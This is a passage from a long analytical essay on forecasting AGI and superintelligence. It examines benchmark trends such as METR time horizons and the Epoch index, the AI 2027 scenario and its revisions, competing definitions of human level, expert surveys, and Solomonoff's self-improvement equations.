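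The equation does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. A point does not measure an amount of work, though when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, set by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. If the old correspondence between scores and time horizons still holds, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months at that rate, close to METR's figure.

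A single score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. (The newsletter has 169 for GPT-6 Astra, probably because later test results changed the fit.) On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Which model ranks higher overall therefore depends on how many mathematics and programming tests the index includes. A forecaster interested in machines that build their successors might reasonably follow the software score instead of the overall one.

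### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning instead of stored knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

On the first version, people in a large 2024 study averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a more private set that December, using a great deal of computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder second version in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle, and the average person scored about 60%, while o3 scored about 3%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on this version. The third version replaces grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover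 both the goal and the rules, which people can generally do.

The foundation's Greg Kamradt called GPT-6 Astra the best model it had ever tested. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, he described "a meaningful step change" in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently the model learns to do so. Launch pages tend to carry favorable opinions, but the remark about efficiency is interesting because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning.

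Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many academic fields, and most have short answers that a program can check. The best models scored under 10% when it appeared in January 2025. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% without search or other tools. Models may lose some points because the official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, found published evidence against the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked.

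Neither test is much use for extrapolation, because a percentage can't rise above 100 and each new version of ARC-AGI starts the scores near the bottom again. The time horizon is attractive because it has no maximum and keeps the same unit when METR adds harder tasks.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose that the best system's time horizon was 40 hours on November 20, 2026, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. A forecaster wants to know when a system will have a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times as long, so the horizon must double log₂(50), or about 5.6, times. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months, until July 2028.

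The table changes one assumption at a time. For the higher success rates, it assumes that later systems' curves have the same slope as GPT-5's, so going from 50% to 80% success requires about two and a half more doublings.

| Change | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 5.6 | April 2028 |
| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5.6 | November 2028 |
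| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 5.6 | November 2029 |
| 80% success | 8.1 | April 2029 |
| 99% success | 13.8 | January 2031 |
| Target of one work-month | 2.1 | July 2027 |
| Target of three work-years | 7.2 | January 2029 |

Combining the assumptions widens the range. With the fastest trend, the horizon reaches one work-month at 50% success in May 2027. With the slowest, it doesn't reach three work-years at 80% success until January 2032. An error in today's horizon matters less, since the date moves by only about four months if the true figure is 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours.

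More testing could narrow down the doubling time, but forecasters would still have to choose a success rate and a target. The right success rate depends on the work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that for something like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. A company that lets an agent run its payroll system unsupervised would presumably want 99.9%. The target is also uncertain, because METR's data don't show whether a machine would need a horizon of a month, a work-year or longer to run a research laboratory.

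Time horizons have recently grown faster than careful forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors and now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours. In November, METR reportedly measured a horizon of one work week, or about 40 hours, which is close to the upper figure in the first forecast and well below the second.

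### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use this method is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over all coding at a leading company and then develop into superintelligence, all during 2027. *AI 2027* bases the first step partly on METR's trend, estimating what time horizon a superhuman programmer would need and when the trend would reach it.

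They gave considerable weight to a version in which growth speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They argued that going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks requires new skills, whereas someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one. If the first doubling takes four months, the series 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. Solomonoff's argument has the same form, but its intervals shrink faster.

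A physicist who blogs as titotal objected in June 2025 that such a curve barely depends on the data. If it starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, it reaches one work-year after about 30 months, and if it starts from 15 seconds, it takes less than 35. If the horizon instead doubled at a constant rate, every four months, the same sixtyfold difference would delay the date by two years. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that progress will speed up, which had little support in the measurements in early 2025. In METR's original paper, an exponential fitted the points much better than a hyperbola.

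Other critics compared the curve with new results in the LessWrong thread where tdo posted GPT-5's scores in August 2025. One noted that the steep curve passed four hours at 80% success by the end of the year, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Another pointed out that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, were at 75%, compared with 85% in the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and largely agreed that the predictions had been too fast. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the whole takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. With more data, they later raised the figure to about 75%.

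By then, however, their forecasts were moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new data. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The lower requirement is his judgment, and measurements of time horizons could not have determined it.

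In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". They wrote that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people strongly disagree about whether the trend should speed up. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling, so uplift goes from 1.5 to 2, 3 and then 5. Uplift is much closer to what an intelligence explosion requires, but it is harder to observe because estimates often rely on what programmers say about their own speed.

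The largest revision came in November, mainly in response to an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress rather than a benchmark. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. Their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of that below 4%. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers without AI, in 2027.

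| Date of forecast | Event | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation, then superintelligence | 2027 |
| February 2026 | The same events at 65% of the pace | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (all authors) | 2027 |

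The dates in the table are for different events, so they don't form a single series. An Automated Coder should arrive well before a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the change between August and November is even larger than it looks beside the April forecast.

The November post supports its date with several simple extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028. They use different measures, including the Epoch index and Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated, so their rough agreement is some evidence for the date. The forecast's weak point is the estimate that contributed most to the revision, which is the only part outsiders can't recalculate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

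### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that its agents did worse on messier ones. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since the people it timed knew nothing about the project beforehand. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time.

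Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is large enough to discredit the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the curve in *AI 2027*, the ratios are over 110. He also finds that the gap is growing. His reconstruction of the best public horizon on September 1 is 26.7 hours, while the internal figures he compares it with are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

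Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. Naam has no direct METR measurements for these models, so he converts their scores on the Epoch index into hours. Employees also chose which internal tasks to give to an AI, and some of those tasks may have been impossible, an objection he discusses. These problems seem unlikely to explain a factor of 33, though, and other tests also suggest a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its own index.

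METR's November update tested judgment directly. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit what is known about the models' training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

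AI could have shorter time horizons on messy work and still improve at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends, with very different horizons, for other kinds of work such as driving and using a computer. If messy work is 33 times harder but AI improves at it equally fast, AI is about five doublings behind on that work, which is 18 months at the current pace. Naam's finding that the gap is widening matters more for forecasts than the gap's size, because a growing lag can't be converted into a fixed delay. He bases it on a few months of data from two companies, so it could easily change.

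The gains on clean tasks are real. METR's test includes 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. Whatever curve or scale is used, people can use Opus 4.6 for work, and it can do things GPT-4 can't. Cotra adds that agents given exact enough instructions have written a working C compiler and similar programs that would take a person weeks or months. METR's figures may therefore be too low for very clean tasks.

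### Tests that fill up

A benchmark stops being informative once the best systems get nearly everything right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say this often happens within two years of a test's release. They also cite evidence of contamination, which occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to prevent contamination.

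*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is about how long a task the model can complete without first writing out its reasoning. An earlier forecast by the same researchers, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes already, so the forecast was clearly too slow. The test can no longer show by how much, because the model solves so much of it that the horizon can only be placed with confidence between 8 minutes and an hour.

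The obvious solution is to write harder tasks, as METR did in November. This gets expensive, because somebody has to spend a week doing each week-long task to time it, and several people should do it to get a reliable average. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a test whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon will last about seven months.

### What an unlimited time horizon would mean

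Beyond some length, tasks may also be divisible into shorter ones. Cotra notes that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, while teams routinely divide a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks. If that always worked, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do a project of any length by dividing it among copies of itself, so its time horizon would be unlimited. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months, but she thinks it might work for surprisingly many projects.

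This is a good argument that the horizon could become infinite, but it also shows that an infinite horizon would mean little. The agent in the example has no ability that it lacked at 80 hours, apart from good project management. The NeurIPS version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* likewise attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. In a simple model where an agent makes a fatal mistake once every m hours on average, its 50% horizon is 0.69 × m. The horizon becomes infinite when the agent stops making fatal mistakes, much as the time between failures did in Ord's question-answering example. The agent would then be perfectly reliable at the kind of software tasks METR sets.

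An AI system that still fails often can have an unlimited horizon if the horizon is defined as the task length at which the system stops doing better than people. People also fail more on longer tasks, and if the system's success rate falls more slowly than theirs, there may be no such length. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion of this possibility, one participant thinks Claude 4.5 had basically caught up with people in this respect. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years. No test contains a task remotely that long, so such a number can only come from extending fitted curves.

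An infinite horizon would still have an enormous economic effect, since machines could take over any software project that someone can specify and check. A singularity forecast also depends on whether better AI systems come mostly from such projects. Choosing a research direction is harder to specify and slow to check, and so is designing a good evaluation, the task on which METR's staff found nothing they could use.

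## Where human and superhuman level are drawn

A forecaster can get a date from a trend only after choosing a level for it to reach. The imaginary chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year was level with its rival at the start and with the champion 16 years later, so the same trend gives two dates for when it plays "as well as a person". Forecasters of human-level AI must make the same choice for all mental abilities at once.

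### Average or cleverest

In his "anthropocentric" argument against the Singularity, Walsh places human intelligence on a spectrum that starts with the cockroach and passes through the mouse. He adds that human intelligence is itself a range, since people differ. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that human-level AI "leads quickly to greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence". Walsh asks whether runaway growth starts when a machine passes the average person or the smartest person who ever lived.

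The gap between human and superhuman level could be large. Suppose that a skill follows a bell curve and that machines improve by one standard deviation a year, enough to go from the average person to someone who beats 84% of people. They would reach the 90th percentile 1.3 years after passing the average, the 99th percentile after 2.3 years, and the one-in-a-million level after 4.8 years. This pace is hypothetical. At a tenth of it, going from average to one in a million would take 48 years.

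Walsh also doubts that anything special happens at human level, wherever one draws it. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought, and he expects AI to do the same for intelligence. Some forecasters reply that people are the only creatures clever enough to design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the runaway process, and they may not be. He accepts that there may be a tipping point somewhere, so his argument works against forecasters who assume it is at human level. It is much weaker against a forecaster who predicts when AI will gain a particular ability, such as doing AI research without help.

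Human level also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology, education and textbooks make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could reach superintelligent level at any task by building a superintelligence and asking it to do the task. The usual remedy is to compare machines with the people of a chosen year. For example, a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would outdo "the median human paid to do that task in 2019" at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. This fixes the standard, but the comparison gets harder to check over time because people stop working the way they did in the chosen year.

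### What would satisfy each definition

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI by an economic standard, which Sarma and colleagues summarize as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. They note that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. If machines could do all office work but no physical work, their status as AGI might depend on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

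*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, instead of drawing a single line. An "Emerging" system is somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

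The word "skilled" strongly affects where the levels fall. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) omits it and describes the levels by the share of "people" that a system outperforms. More than 99% of people speak no Finnish, so by that description a program with a phrasebook would count as a virtuoso Finnish translator. Papers also differ on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates it superhuman, while the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places it one level lower, at virtuoso.

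*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its "AGI score" covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each contributing up to 10% and measured with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. A system needs 100% to count as AGI.

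| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

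The equal weights are arbitrary. They affect how far a system seems to be from passing, but not whether it passes, because a system with full marks in everything gets 100% under any weights. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and a straight line through both scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a forecaster who extrapolates the total is assuming that somebody will solve a problem on which these models show no progress.

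Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticize existing tests for lacking solid comparisons with people. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, also has ten parts, but the list is different. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these faculties. The framework omits speed, which is worth a tenth of the AGI score, because speed depends partly on hardware.

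They propose to find the human level by measuring it:

- Researchers recruit a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
- These people do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
- For each faculty, the researchers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and they estimate the uncertainty.

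A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty in the best score is hard to estimate. That score also depends on how many people take part, since the best of a million will usually be much better than the best of a thousand. They illustrate the method with invented systems, and they think good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

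| Definition | Compared with | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified people | Most economically valuable work |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Skilled adults | Reach the 50th percentile across a wide range of tasks |
| AGI score | A well-educated adult | Get full marks in ten abilities |
| Cognitive framework, middle profile | Adults with secondary education | Beat the median in ten faculties |
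| *From AGI to ASI* | The median person | Match that person on most cognitive tasks |

To match humans, a machine has to score above the median of the baseline sample in all ten faculties, a test that most people in the sample would fail. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would.

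### GPT-5 under different definitions

Whether GPT-5 is AGI depends on the definition. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, it scored 57% in 2025, 43 points short of AGI. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in long-term memory storage, so improvements in the other nine abilities could not raise its total above 90%. On the Levels of AGI scale, however, it is at least an "Emerging AGI", the weakest form, because that level only requires a system to be somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks.

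Later progress also counts differently under the two definitions. One of the AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list for 2026 is generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Such results can raise a system's mathematics rating far above "Competent" on the Levels of AGI scale, but they add nothing to the AGI score, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics.

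*From AGI to ASI* and the cognitive framework set different thresholds, even though they come from the same company and share two co-authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe. *From AGI to ASI* requires median human level on "most" cognitive tasks. Under the cognitive framework, a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system that beat the median person at everything except remembering could therefore be AGI in the first paper and fall short in the second.

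Test results also depend on what counts as part of the system. Suppose an AI agent can't store new memories but writes notes to a file and rereads them the next day. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the agent might pass a memory test. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, and that internet access would turn a test of historical memory into a test of searching. They require at least that people in the baseline get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, try to test the underlying abilities and avoid relying on tasks that a system could solve by compensating for a weakness, so the same agent might still score zero. Letting a model keep notes is much easier than giving it a new kind of memory, so this choice could move the date of AGI considerably.

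### The bar for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote months before the AGI score, argues that AGI has no clear threshold because AI abilities are uneven. It recommends watching specific high-stakes abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could fail to qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes, yet still be a national security concern. The paper calls "superintelligence" a more useful term and defines it as AI vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks.

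Genewein and colleagues define "vastly" more concretely. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so on virtually all tasks. It should also be faster, say by a factor of ten, so that it would do a decade of the experts' work in a year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence to do the work. The comparison is with a large group because a single AI system may consist of millions of copies working together.

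There is a lot of room between this and AGI. A system that was as good as human experts in every field, but no better, would fall in between. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, which seems right, because nobody is an expert in everything.

The extra distance may add less time than expected. With 20,000 experts working for a decade, the bar is 200,000 work-years on one problem. The time-horizon trend that doubles every 3.6 months reaches one work-year in July 2028 and 200,000 work-years in late 2033. With the older doubling time of 196 days, it reaches one work-year in November 2029 and 200,000 in 2039. This calculation unrealistically treats a decade of work by a whole research field as one long software task, but it shows that the choice of threshold affects the date less when growth is faster.

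Nobody can run the comparison directly, because thousands of experts would have to spend ten years working with old technology. Long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science are a partial substitute. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an old assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, among the things AI has produced. Researchers had not found a refutation themselves, though tens of thousands of them never worked on it together. The requirement to cover "virtually all tasks" is a much bigger obstacle for current systems.

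Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its performance. This would solve the moving line problem, because people could use any tools they liked, including the AI itself. It would also set a higher bar, perhaps much higher, if people can keep adding something useful to very advanced systems. They kept the first definition, partly because the second could suggest that people had become obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

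### Every task and every occupation

The clearest evidence that wording moves dates comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about human-level performance in two ways:

- For 1,714 respondents the target was "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
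- For 774 respondents it was "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do each of them better and at lower cost than human workers.

Both questions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. It gave a 10% chance of the first by 2027 and of the second by 2037. These gaps are surprising because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the paper's 2025 journal version that two earlier surveys found the same pattern.

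| Survey | Every task (50% date) | Every occupation (50% date) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through such examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupation", or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

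The answers about the last occupations to be automated count somewhat against the idea that physical work explains the gap. Respondents most often named the category "Computer and Mathematical" (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). If they had mainly doubted robots' manual skill, they would presumably have named more manual trades. The effect of working through examples seems more plausible, because it is easy to agree that machines will do "every task" without picturing any. But the survey can't settle this, since the two sets of questions differed in several ways at once.

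The journal version adds a third estimate, based on how far respondents said their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. This makes 2116 look like the outlier, although the third estimate is for separate areas of AI and assumes that the last part of the progress is no harder than the first.

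The forecast dates also depended on the question format, even when the definition stayed the same. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so their 2047 date gives both equal weight.

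### The 2026 expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a more recent source of forecasts, a panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. Its organizers asked about AGI in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their unusually detailed definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

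The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. For superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, it is 2047. The word "if" makes a difference. An 80% chance of it happening at all, times a 50% chance by 2050, is only 40%. The experts' 75% date is 2065, which gives 60% by then, so an even chance comes in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions need not fit together.)

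The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite whether AGI will exist. According to comments on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the organizers blurred this distinction in an earlier survey when they reported a 23% figure for a "rapid" progress scenario by 2030 as an ordinary probability. After criticism from titotal and others, they changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario. The 2026 post also has two versions of the line, since a footnote describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

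This target is easier than the one in the 2023 survey in that it leaves out physical work, allows failure on one task in ten, and lets the machine cost more than a person. But the machine also has to beat a very good professional, be on sale, and convince a majority of the panel. The experts' date is 2050, three years later than the 2023 survey's, despite two and a half years of rapid progress between the surveys. The difference in wording could explain some of this, but so could the choice of people, since the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

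A survey on machine intelligence conducted in 2012 and 2013 had a similar problem with its respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI and only 29 from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. The conference group was also the most likely to reply. People who devote their careers to building AGI may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

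### How much of the disagreement definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND in 2026 and concluded that unclear definitions cause "some, but not all" of the disagreement about dates. They list eight definitions of AGI and separate three events that people often treat as one. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely, and later still it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, although Sarma and colleagues expect software to spread faster.

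The review itself mixes up definitions. One chapter describes the 2023 survey's target as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from the survey of 2012 and 2013, and it is a much lower bar than the 2023 survey's target of doing every task better and more cheaply. The summary also attributes the late date for full automation to the need for economic deployment, which respondents were told to ignore.

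Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people often disagree even when they answer the same precise question. In a 2025 survey that the review cites, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%, though the question leaves little room for different ideas of intelligence. The researchers in the 2023 survey also had a clear enough definition, but they underestimated AI. They expected it to need 27 years for a problem of this kind. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list an AI-constructed proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems, can break down in finite time.

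Forecasters who agree on a number can also disagree about the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists who expected similar effects gave very different reasons. Some thought that high company valuations and the rush to build data centers were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to increase companies' revenues dramatically without adding staff. The two groups should react in opposite ways to the same news.

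People who agree about the near future can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for a wait of several decades, draw different conclusions from progress on benchmarks because they disagree about how much further change each improvement in AI will cause. A better definition of AGI would not settle that disagreement.

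## From human level to runaway improvement

Reaching human level, however one defines it, does not by itself start runaway improvement. A singularity forecast also has to assume that AI systems will do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that each improvement will bring the next one sooner. Hardly anyone doubts that recursive self-improvement can speed research up somewhat, but people disagree about whether the speed-up grows with each round or runs out.

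### Solomonoff's equations

The usual version of Solomonoff's argument, in which doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on and reach infinity after four years, does not appear in the original paper. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a slower trend, in which the cost of computing halved every four years, and wrote down two equations:

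dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is yearly spending on AI researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community with machines.
- The number 0.1733 makes x double every four years for as long as c stays at 1.

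More researchers make computing cheaper, so the budget buys still more researchers. In the equations, c reaches infinity after about 4½ years if the budget R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21½ years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match the computer science community, would therefore have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would have an R of 0.1 and reach the infinity point 11 years later.

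He wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. This changes the date very little, because in the equations the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and passes a hundredfold about six weeks before the infinity point. The more doubtful assumption is in the second equation, where doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which computing improves, no matter how much it has already improved.

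### The growth equation

More recent models often reduce the feedback to a single equation, which Ord traces to the economics of growth:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is whatever is growing, k sets the pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. If A starts at 1, the solutions are:

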